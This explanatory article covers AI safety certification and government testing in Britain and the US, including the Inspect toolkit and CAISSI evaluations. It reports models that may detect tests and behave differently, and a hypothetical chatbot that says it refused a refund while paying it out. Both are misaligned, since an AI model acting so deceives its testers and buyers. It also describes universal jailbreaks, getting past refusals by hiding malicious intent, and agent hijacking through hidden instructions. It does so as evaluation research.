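# Government testing tools for AI and the certification of AI systems: what a safety certificate could verify

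## What a safety certificate is

A safety certificate is a signed statement by a named body that a named object met stated criteria at a stated time. Such bodies certify aircraft, lifts and household appliances, as well as companies, laboratories and people. Several governments now test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for safety and security, and some are moving towards certifying the systems, the firms that build them or the testers.

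The MOT, the United Kingdom's periodic roadworthiness test for vehicles, shows how narrow such a statement can be. An MOT certificate can be correct even if the car's brakes fail the day after the test. According to *The MOT certificate*, the Northern Ireland government's guidance for drivers on nidirect, the certificate relates only to the condition of the testable items at the time of the test. Drivers should not treat it as evidence of the car's condition at any other time, its general mechanical state, or its full compliance with the law on how vehicles are built and used.

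Buyers want certificates because they usually cannot examine the goods themselves. The economist George Akerlof described a "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones and so discount every seller's claims, leaving sellers unable to profit from quality. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) finds this condition in the market for AI. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, of whom 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to do well financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The survey is small, and the paper is hardly neutral, since it proposes independent certification as the remedy. Still, certificates are meant for buyers like these, who value quality but have trouble recognising it.

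### The parts of a certificate

A certificate has seven parts: an object, a claim, criteria, evidence, an issuer, a validity period, and conditions for withdrawal. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the vocabulary maintained by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object may be a product, a service, a design, a set of data, a person, an organisation or even a claim.

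The claim is what the issuer asserts about the object, and the criteria are the written requirements the claim is based on, usually a published standard. The criteria can easily fail to cover everything the claim implies. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a coffee pot. The buyer wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord, not the heating element, so a pot that fully meets the standard can still give its owner a shock.

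For products, the rules on certificates come from ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for certifiers whose clauses the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reproduces in a checklist. A certificate must identify the certifier, the client, the date, the scope and any expiry date, and an authorised person must sign it. According to *Scope of certification*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), the scope identifies the product, the certification scheme, and the standard with its date of publication.

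That list does not include evidence. The certifier must document its results but keep its records confidential, and it must at least confirm that a given certificate is valid when someone asks. Unless the scheme requires more, an outsider can learn that a certificate is genuine without learning what evidence supports it.

Not every certificate expires. Some schemes rely on surveillance, which means checking whether a certificate still holds after it is issued. ISO/IEC 17065 requires these checks when the maker may keep using the certifier's mark, and otherwise leaves them to the scheme's rules. If a check finds a confirmed failure, the certifier can attach conditions to the certificate, narrow its scope, suspend it or withdraw it. When the maker changes the product, the certifier must consider the change and decide how to respond. The standard does not specify how large a change must be to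 require a new evaluation, which leaves a good deal to judgement when the product is software.

### Tests, audits, declarations and licences

People use "certified", "tested", "audited" and "approved" almost interchangeably. The activities behind the words differ in what they produce.

| Activity | What it produces | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A measurement of some characteristic by a set method | A blood test |
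| Inspection | A judgement on whether an item meets requirements, often from experience | The regular check of a fire extinguisher |
| Audit | Findings from records and interviews on whether an organisation follows set rules | An accountant's examination of a charity's books |
| Supplier's declaration | The maker's own written statement that its product conforms | A kettle maker's declaration behind the CE mark |
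| Certification | An independent body's written statement that an object conforms | The ENERGY STAR label on a refrigerator |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent | Approval of the laboratory that runs the blood test |
| Licence | Legal permission to do something | A driving licence |

A test produces a result, but as Carnahan and Phelps explain, it does not include an attestation, the formal statement that the object has met the requirements. For example, a laboratory can report a score of 97% without saying whether that is good enough. Someone must review the result and decide, and under ISO/IEC 17065 that person must have taken no part in the evaluation.

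Unlike a certificate, which only asserts a fact, a licence grants permission. The law often links the two. For example, according to nidirect, it is generally an offence to use a car that is old enough to need testing on a public road without a current test certificate.

### Who assesses, and who checks the assessor

A first-party assessment is made by the maker or owner of the object being assessed. A second-party assessment is made by a buyer or user, or by their representative. Only a third party, which is independent of the maker and has no interest in the object as a user, can certify it.

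Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an assessment is still first-party if a company hires a consultant to do it and controls the work. Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail or misbehave, therefore remains the developer's own assessment when an outside firm does it under the developer's direction. The definitions also count regulators and government purchasing agencies as representatives of users, so a state institute that tests a model on the public's behalf would probably be a second party, however independent of the developer it is.

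Often the maker's own declaration is enough. Carnahan and Phelps say that declarations generally suit cases where failure has minor consequences, where penalties deter bad products, or where bad products can be removed from the market. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, removal is impossible because nobody can recall the copies.

Third-party certification depends on a chain of organisations:

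1. A standard-setter writes the requirements. ISO itself certifies nobody, so "certified by ISO" is always a mistake.
2. An accreditation body checks that certifiers and laboratories are competent. Its own rulebook is ISO/IEC 17011.
3. A certifier assesses the client. Bodies that certify products work under ISO/IEC 17065, and bodies that certify management systems, the ways in which organisations run their affairs, work under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Testing laboratories, which supply much of the evidence, work under ISO/IEC 17025.
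4. The product or organisation at the end receives the certificate.

In autumn 2025, Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, was building such a chain for AI. It was assessing certifiers that wanted to certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and observing audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI and LRQA, were close to completing the assessment. BSI now lists accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three national bodies on *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, a sales page for a different scheme.

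Each organisation in the chain vouches for the competence of the one below it. The accreditation body does not test the product again. At the top, the accreditation bodies declare their own conformity, and their peers do some checking. Accreditation is generally optional. ISO advises customers to look for it but adds that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

There is also a shortage of people qualified to assess AI. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the British technology ministry, DSIT, counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK, with independent third-party firms a relatively small part of the market. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the ministry considered vouching for assessors by certifying individual professionals or the procedures they use, such as a bias audit,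 but the government thought a regulated professional body might be premature.

### Why AI models are hard to certify

A certifier can test a few kettles and draw conclusions about a million, because an engineer specified the heating element and the factory makes the same one every time. An AI model's behaviour instead comes from training on data, so no design document specifies what the model will do in a given case. The same question can produce different answers on different runs, which makes a single test weak evidence. One model may draft letters, write software and advise patients, and criteria that suit one of these uses can miss what matters in another. Developers also update their models often, sometimes without changing the product name. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the British government's digital office, gives learning from data, probabilistic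 behaviour and change over time as reasons why the usual software tests fall short, and warns that a system can work in the laboratory and fail in real conditions. Papakonstantinou and colleagues add that the more capable models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour to it.

### One chatbot, three certificates

Suppose an online shop wants to buy a chatbot that answers customers' questions about refunds and can pay out up to £50 without asking a human. The vendor's website displays a certificate.

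The certificate might cover the vendor's management process, under ISO/IEC 42001. The shop may then infer that the vendor has a documented way of identifying and treating AI risks, and that an outside auditor has examined it. This is useful when choosing between vendors, since a firm with no such process may not notice when its product goes wrong. The shop cannot infer anything about refunds from the certificate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that the certificate does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), on AI that controls physical machinery, likewise separates conformity to the standard from the safety of a deployed system.

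The certificate might instead be for a test score. Say that version 4.2 of the chatbot answered 97% of 1,000 refund questions correctly, against a pass mark of 95%. The shop would then know that this version of the chatbot itself passed on those questions under that scoring rule. If the shop's customers asked 10,000 questions of the same kind a month, about 300 would get a wrong answer and the certificate would still be true. The shop would not know from the certificate whether the errors were trivial or cost £50 each. The vendor also tested the chatbot without this shop's refund policy, customer records or payment system. Papakonstantinou and colleagues distinguish outputs, which testers measure in controlled settings, from outcomes, which are the effects on people once a system is in use.

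The third possibility is a certificate of fitness for one use. It might cover this version of the chatbot, connected to these tools, handling refunds of up to £50 in English, with a human on call for disputes, until a stated date. The shop can infer more from this certificate than from the other two, because an assessor has judged the whole arrangement acceptable for roughly the job in hand. It is also the certificate that most easily stops applying. If the shop raises the limit to £500 or lets the chatbot change customers' addresses, the new use is outside the certificate's scope, and if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the shop is no longer using the version that was certified.

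A certificate close to this last kind is already on sale. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, systems that take actions with tools over many steps. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide on the website of a customer-service agent, describes a certificate that typically covers a specific product and lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid. Intercom, the company behind Fin, holds one and reports quarterly adversarial testing across more than a thousand risk scenarios. The guide also states that the certificate does not guarantee safety and advises buyers to ask for the full report as well as the badge. BSI, which audits operational controls for the scheme, advertises it in stronger terms, as a way to demonstrate that agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise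 deployment".

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Zeltser points out that the scheme does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows the certificate will cover. The vendor also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that the certificate makes possible, so one firm holds most of the roles from standard-setter to certifier. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the risk AIUC keeps. The shop can follow Zeltser's advice to find out which agent,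 tools and model versions the auditor covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

Six questions bring out what a certificate is worth, and they apply to an airliner or a car engine as well as to a chatbot:

1. What is the object? It may be a model, one version of it, a product built on it, the company that sells it, or the laboratory that tested it.
2. What is the claim, and do the criteria cover the thing that the buyer cares about?
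3. What is the evidence, who gathered it, and who is allowed to see it?
4. Who issues the certificate, and who pays? A certifier whose client can take its business elsewhere has a reason to be lenient.
5. How long does the certificate last, and does anybody check the object in the meantime?
6. What happens when the object changes? Somebody has to report the change, and somebody needs the power to suspend or withdraw the certificate.

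## Britain: the Inspect toolkit and tests before release

The British government tests AI models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which often examines the most capable ones before their developers release them. No British public body certifies AI models as safe. AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can see how such a test works.

### How Inspect runs a test

AISI released Inspect in May 2024 under an open-source licence, which lets anyone run it, read its code or change it. A test in Inspect has six parts:

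1. The dataset is a list of samples. Each sample has an input, usually a question or an instruction, and a target, which is the right answer or a guide for marking.
2. The task joins the dataset to a way of answering and a way of marking. It also sets limits on time or messages, and the number of times to repeat each sample.
3. The solver produces the answer. The simplest solver sends the question to the model and takes the reply. An agent is a solver that works in a loop: the model asks to use a tool, Inspect runs the tool and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.
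4. The sandbox is a separate computing environment in which Inspect runs the model's commands. It protects the tester's own machines from code that the model writes.
5. The scorer compares the outcome with the target. It may look for an exact phrase, inspect a file that the model has changed, or ask a second model to grade a long answer.
6. The log is a file that holds the settings, the questions, the model's messages and tool calls, and the marks.

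The solver can change the result a great deal. A model that fails a hacking exercise when it has one attempt and no tools may succeed with a command line and an hour to work. Elicitation is the testers' term for trying to draw out a model's best performance, and a low score can result from weak elicitation as easily as from a weak model.

Suppose the online shop from the previous section wants to test its refund chatbot, which has a £50 limit. The shop writes 40 customer messages. In one, a customer reports that a £34 kettle arrived cracked, and the target is a refund of £34. In another, a customer wants £72 back and says a manager has already agreed, and the target is to pay nothing and pass the case to a human. The solver is the chatbot, running as an agent with one tool that looks up orders and another that pays refunds. Both tools work on a dummy database in the sandbox, so no money moves.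 Because the chatbot can answer differently each time, the task repeats every message five times, for a total of 200 runs.

After each run the scorer checks the payments in the dummy database. It ignores what the chatbot said, since a chatbot may tell a customer that it has refused a refund and then issue it anyway. Suppose the chatbot gets 186 runs right, a score of 93%. It handles 36 of the messages correctly every time, and all 14 errors are on the other four.

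Inspect can also report a standard error, which estimates how much the score might change with a different set of similar questions. Here it is about 3.4 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 100%. A tester who treated the 200 runs as 200 separate questions would calculate a standard error of only 1.8 points, making the test look almost twice as precise as it is.

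The most useful finding is that in all four of the troublesome messages, the customer claims that a manager has approved the payment. The chatbot pays out in 14 of the 20 runs of these messages, and a dishonest customer would need to know only that claim to exploit it. Anyone with the log can find this pattern by reading the failed runs, but someone who saw only the average score on a certificate could not.

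| What an outsider wants to know | What the log contains | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Which system did the shop test? | The model's name, its settings and the versions of the test software | Whether the vendor has since changed the model behind that name |
| What did the shop ask? | All 40 messages and their targets | Whether real customers write messages like these |
| What did the chatbot do? | Every message and tool call in the 200 runs | How it behaves with the shop's live payment system |
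| Was the marking right? | The mark for each run, which the outsider can recalculate with a stricter scorer | Whether the targets match the shop's actual refund policy |
| Was this the only attempt? | The date of this test and whether it finished | Earlier tests that the shop chose not to share |

Inspect does not sign its logs, and anyone who holds the file can edit it. A certifier would therefore have to run the test itself or get the log directly from a tester it trusts. The log also contains the test's questions and answers. If it is published, a developer may train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score would then mean much less.

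### What the institute tests, and why nobody passes

The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so developers give it access by agreement, and the amount of access varies. At a minimum, testers send questions to an unreleased model over the internet, as a customer would. Some developers give more access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models that do not refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse. AISI's testers sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

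If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to answer or its safeguards blocked the answer. With a second version that never refuses, AISI can measure what information the model can provide, then use the public version to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

Most of the tests concern severe harms. AISI examines whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyber-attacks, and whether it could act on its own in ways that people would struggle to control. It also studies safeguards and some wider social effects, such as persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots.

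AISI publishes some of its findings. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its American counterpart on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Anthropic model solved 36% of the hacking tasks that AISI rated at apprentice level, against 29% for the best earlier model in the comparison. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that two years later a pair of OpenAI tools needed only five hours to beat AISI's toughest hacking exercise. AISI withholds the most dangerous questions and answers, for good reason, so outsiders have to take many of the most important results on trust, although they can check the software in full.

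None of these reports gives a model a pass or a fail. When the government set up the institute, it said the tests would not aim to designate any system as safe and developers would remain responsible for their decisions to release. Britain also has no threshold that a model would have to meet to pass. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, starting with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee thinks government, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. On that view, AISI would overstep by choosing the threshold itself.

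The results do not divide neatly into pass and fail either. In December 2025 AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, its experts needed about ten minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A strict pass mark would fail both models and hide this difference. With a lenient one, someone would have to decide how many hours of expert resistance is enough, and the answer depends on who the attackers are and how much damage they could do.

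Failing to find a danger is even weaker evidence. The testers may have had too little time or used poor elicitation, and AISI has found that some models produce text stating that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside tests. The developer can also keep training the model after AISI has tested it. An AISI report has an object, evidence and a taxpayer-funded issuer, but it contains no claim that the model meets a standard and therefore has no expiry date.

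### The dispute over compulsory tests

In autumn 2026 ministers seemed to be moving towards a law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A few days later he said that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences, as Stan (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*. By 12 October the Chinese technology news site TMTPost (2026) was reporting that the government planned to make frontier developers submit safety reports and accept monitoring. The next day Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, described planned changes to legislation. But Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government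 struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

In its report of 18 November, the committee praised AISI's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of statutory powers of access, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of safety evidence before release, and of a power to halt deployment. In early December the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also called for testing before release to become the norm.

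The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty on 6 December. He told the BBC that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, and that no single country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reported Reynolds's view that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Officials also worry that AISI might lose its current early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to The Guardian, cited by Constantin.

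Reynolds has a point about leverage. The committee itself says that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. And in 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, blaming regulatory uncertainty. Byrne replies that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, as it does for other imports. Neither side can be sure what developers would do, and much would depend on the burden. A duty to lend AISI a model for a few weeks would burden a developer far less than a rule that let the government block the model's release. The committee lists those two powers separately, and Parliament could grant the first without the second.

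The fear of losing access is also an argument against the present arrangement. AISI takes no fee from the firms whose models it tests, but it depends on them to provide the models. If officials hesitate over a new regulator because developers might withdraw, AISI has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, whether or not it has acted on that reason. A legal right of access would remove it.

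### The roadmap: certify the assessors first

The assurance roadmap that DSIT published in September 2025, under the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, covers commercial assessors. It considered certifying professionals or their procedures, as mentioned earlier, and the law firm Burges Salmon lists a third option, accrediting the firms that do the work. None of the three would certify an AI product. A customer would learn that the auditor was qualified, or that the bias audit followed an approved method, but would still have to read the findings to learn about the product.

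DSIT chose to start with a framework for professionals and leave process certification and the accreditation of firms until that framework is sound, mainly because there is little yet to certify against. Wiggin (2025), another law firm, notes that the first of four barriers to the market listed in the roadmap is a lack of standard benchmarks of quality among assessors. The others are a shortage of skills, assessors' limited access to information about the systems they examine, and too little innovation in methods. A certified process could also go out of date quickly when models change every few months, while a competent person can adapt.

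According to the UK government's summary, the plan has three practical parts: a consortium to prepare the ground for an AI assurance profession, a framework of the skills assessors need, and a fund for new assurance methods. BCS, the professional body for computing, expected the consortium to spend its first year on foundations such as a code of ethics, with professional certification to come later. Meanwhile, commercial certifiers have gone ahead, and BSI launched its own schemes in 2026.

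The roadmap is also meant to help the assurance industry grow. DSIT put the British market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI came down, which would take growth of about 30% a year. The projection comes from a ministry that wants the industry to succeed. Qualified assessors would help buyers, but qualifications do little to give assessors access to information. An excellent auditor who sees only the documents that a vendor selects can still reach the wrong conclusion, and the roadmap's preferred model does not solve that problem.

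### Measurement before certification

The new fund supports the Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for the science of measurement. AI testing lacks the traceability found in NPL's traditional work. For example, a chain of calibrations, each with a known uncertainty, links a shop's scales to a national standard. A chatbot's score of 93% on a set of refund questions has no comparable link. Another tester with different questions, a different solver and a different scorer could report 80% for the same chatbot, and no agreed reference exists to show which figure is more accurate.

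In September 2026 the centre opened a call for evidence on AI testing, evaluation and assurance, which closed on 9 October. The answers will help the centre decide which testing problems to take on first, according to Crick (2026) in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*. The centre asked all respondents about gaps in what they can test, what prevents them from filling those gaps, and where public support would help. NPL sought answers from buyers and regulators as well as developers and assessors. The call focused on methods, measures, tools and testing infrastructure, and left governance largely to others.

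Crick stresses that a prospective user needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they carry over to the user's own setting. Better measurement could help a lot with the first two. A laboratory could publish rules for reporting the uncertainty in repeated runs, so that 40 questions run five times are not treated as 200 different questions. The last is harder, because the same system may work with different data and different amounts of human supervision in every organisation that buys it. In 2026 the national measurement laboratory was still asking which problems to tackle, and a certifier who wants to write "accurate to within two points" on a certificate for an AI system has no settled method to cite.

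### A safety certificate for school software

Britain's closest thing to a government AI certificate is a proposed scheme for products used in schools. Kenney (2026) first reported the plan in October 2026, in *Ministers plan 'ed tech certification scheme'*, after a government-funded pilot found that schools struggled to work out which products would meet their needs. The Department for Education (DfE) published its consultation, *Introducing a certification scheme for assuring edtech and AI product safety*, on 10 November.

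The proposal covers much more than chatbots. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, mentions filtering tools and management information systems, the databases in which schools keep pupils' records. Tes, in *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026), adds AI tutoring tools and platforms for pupils with special educational needs. The certificate would address safety, so a product could presumably earn one even if pupils learned little from it. One criterion is that vendors design their products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children".

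That wording is close to the Department for Education's existing guidance, *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2025), which describes what AI products for schools and colleges in England should do to count as safe. Its headings include filtering, monitoring, security, privacy, testing, governance, cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The department added standards on children's development in January 2026.

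Some of these criteria can be tested with a tool like Inspect. An assessor could send a tutoring tool 500 messages that ask for violent or sexual material and count how many get through the filter. Emotional harm is much harder to test, because a child's dependence on a friendly tutor may become apparent only after months of use and varies from child to child. An assessor could check that the tool never claims to have feelings and that it refers a distressed pupil to an adult. These design features make harm less likely, but an assessor who relied on them could certify only that the vendor had taken those precautions.

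Existing schemes show the risk of claiming more. In evidence to MPs, the EDDS Institute said that certification of education technology relies heavily on vendors' own documents and policy statements, with little independent checking of how the systems behave. The UK Safer Internet Centre accredits school filtering systems against set standards. Powell, in *School Issued Devices Should Not Rely on Filtering Alone* (2026), says that this accreditation is "not a guarantee", that it covers filtering but not monitoring, and that schools still need to test what they use.

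The DfE plans to run its scheme in-house. It would have less reason than a commercial certifier to be lenient, but it would need staff who can test AI products, and AISI and private firms compete for the same people. Handling updates could take the most work. Many tutoring tools run on another company's model, and when that company replaces the model, the tool may respond differently to a distressed child even though the vendor has changed nothing. To keep the tool's certificate valid, the DfE would have to retest it or the vendor would have to stay on the old version of the model.

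The scheme would probably start as voluntary. Tes reports that products "will have to meet" safety standards, but according to Lucas, ministers would make participation a legal requirement only if too few vendors took part. The government is thus willing to threaten makers of school software with the kind of compulsion that Reynolds has ruled out for frontier developers. It has more bargaining power over the school vendors, because a firm that sells record-keeping software to English schools cannot easily take its business elsewhere, while losing British customers would matter much less to a company that sells its models worldwide.

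## The United States: voluntary evaluations and a classified benchmark

The American counterpart of Britain's AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards institute NIST. It tests AI models, usually by agreement with their developers, and like AISI it does not certify them. A second scheme began in June 2026, when President Donald Trump ordered a classified test of how well AI models can hack. That scheme officially labels some models as powerful, but the label does not assure that they are safe.

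CAISSI started as the US AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and it took its present name in autumn 2026. Its earlier reports use the older name. NIST's newer documents also use "SI", for super intelligence, where the older ones use "AI".

### Agreements with American developers, reports on Chinese models

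The centre's mission statement, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyber-attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Its first agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, for the same reason they do so for AISI. The agreements also allow for tests in classified settings.

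Very little of this work reaches the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The model assessments NIST has listed since 2025 cover Chinese models, namely DeepSeek (in two rounds), two versions of Z.ai's GLM, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Anyone can download these open-weight models, so the centre needs no permission to test them or publish the results. An outsider can therefore read far more about them than about the American models the centre examined before release.

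The centre also has a stake in the comparison, because its mission includes ensuring American dominance of international standards and guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Readers therefore have reason to check how it measured Chinese models when it reports that they are behind. The centre describes its methods in some detail.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

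CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks from five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For multi-step tasks, it ran the models with an agent built into Inspect, the British toolkit. The table gives six of the nine results.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
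|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 90% | 91% | 96% |
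| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve advanced high-school mathematics problems | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek's model is close to its American rivals on the last three benchmarks but far behind on the first three, none of which DeepSeek used in its own technical report. DeepSeek's figures put the model roughly level with American models that were two months old, while the centre put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests accounts for much of that difference. A certificate that quoted only the benchmarks DeepSeek selected could have overstated the model's ability even if every number was accurate.

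The centre took two precautions against the same fault in its own work. It committed to a list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop any that gave unwelcome results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up properly.

To reduce each AI model's results to one figure, the centre used item response theory, a method from school examinations. The method assigns each model an unknown ability, θ, and each task an unknown difficulty, δ. The chance that the model gets the task right is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The centre estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then rescales ability so that 200 extra points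 multiply the odds of success by about three.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points (±28), and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This gap implies that DeepSeek's model has about a 7% chance of solving a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving.

Using a single score like this assumes that one underlying ability explains performance on every kind of task. The table suggests otherwise, since DeepSeek's model nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solves fewer than half as many hacking challenges. Anyone worried about cyber-attacks needs the hacking result, because the overall score would mislead them. In a later report, the centre fitted a separate scale for cyber capabilities.

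The report also lists several limitations. The centre ran only some of the 285 hacking challenges on DeepSeek's model and used the statistical model to estimate the full score. Its SWE-Bench results tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, tools and budgets. A few outside parties may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks. PortBench is the centre's own benchmark and is not public, so outsiders cannot rerun it.

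DeepSeek's model was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with its cost ranging from 53% less to 41% more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met the centre's conditions for a comparison. The result still differs from the previous year's, when NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* placed DeepSeek's models behind on both cost and performance. The 2026 evaluation did not cover safeguards, so it supports claims about the model's capabilities but not about what it will refuse to do.

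### Safeguards in GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) does cover safeguards. The centre sent the model 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The centre then gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to build a working attack on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 refused none of these, although each could run to 300 turns.

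The second set of tasks lacked the openly malicious wording. A certificate stating that GLM-5.2 "refuses most malicious cyber requests" would have been true, but an attacker could have avoided the refusals by not revealing the motive.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models in the comparison. The centre measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result does not show how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon. GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. When the centre's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as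 long as the closed American ones.

The centre obtained all these findings by downloading the model's weights and running them on its own servers, and it warns that Z.ai's online service might behave differently. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the centre treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

The American models in the report raise a similar difficulty. The centre switched off the safeguards that developers add around the models for the capability tests, then switched them on again for the safeguard tests. "Opus 4.8" in the report therefore refers to two configurations, only one of which is on sale. The issuer of a certificate would have to specify which configuration it covers.

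The report also went out of date quickly, because Z.ai released a newer version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, 37 days after the report came out on 8 July. On 17 September the centre published an assessment of GLM-5.3, which it judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison deserves the same caution as DeepSeek's.

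The research group Epoch AI provides a more independent estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. This is close to the centre's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the centre's figure covers all five fields.

CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI had put the model online on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. Testing an open-weight model can only make a difference before the weights are released, but neither institute had any power to stop the release.

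### How NIST wants testers to measure

NIST also writes guidance for tests run by others. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. AI 800-3, as NIST summarises it, argues that evaluators get more valid statistics if they adopt an explicit statistical model for analysing their results. The refund chatbot from the previous section, which scored 93% on 40 messages repeated five times each, shows why this matters. If the claim concerns only those 40 messages, the standard error is about one percentage point, because the only uncertainty comes from the chatbot answering differently on different runs. The standard error rises to 3.4 points if the claim concerns refund messages in general, since the 40 are then a sample. A certificate that gave either figure without stating which claim it applied to would be hard to interpret.

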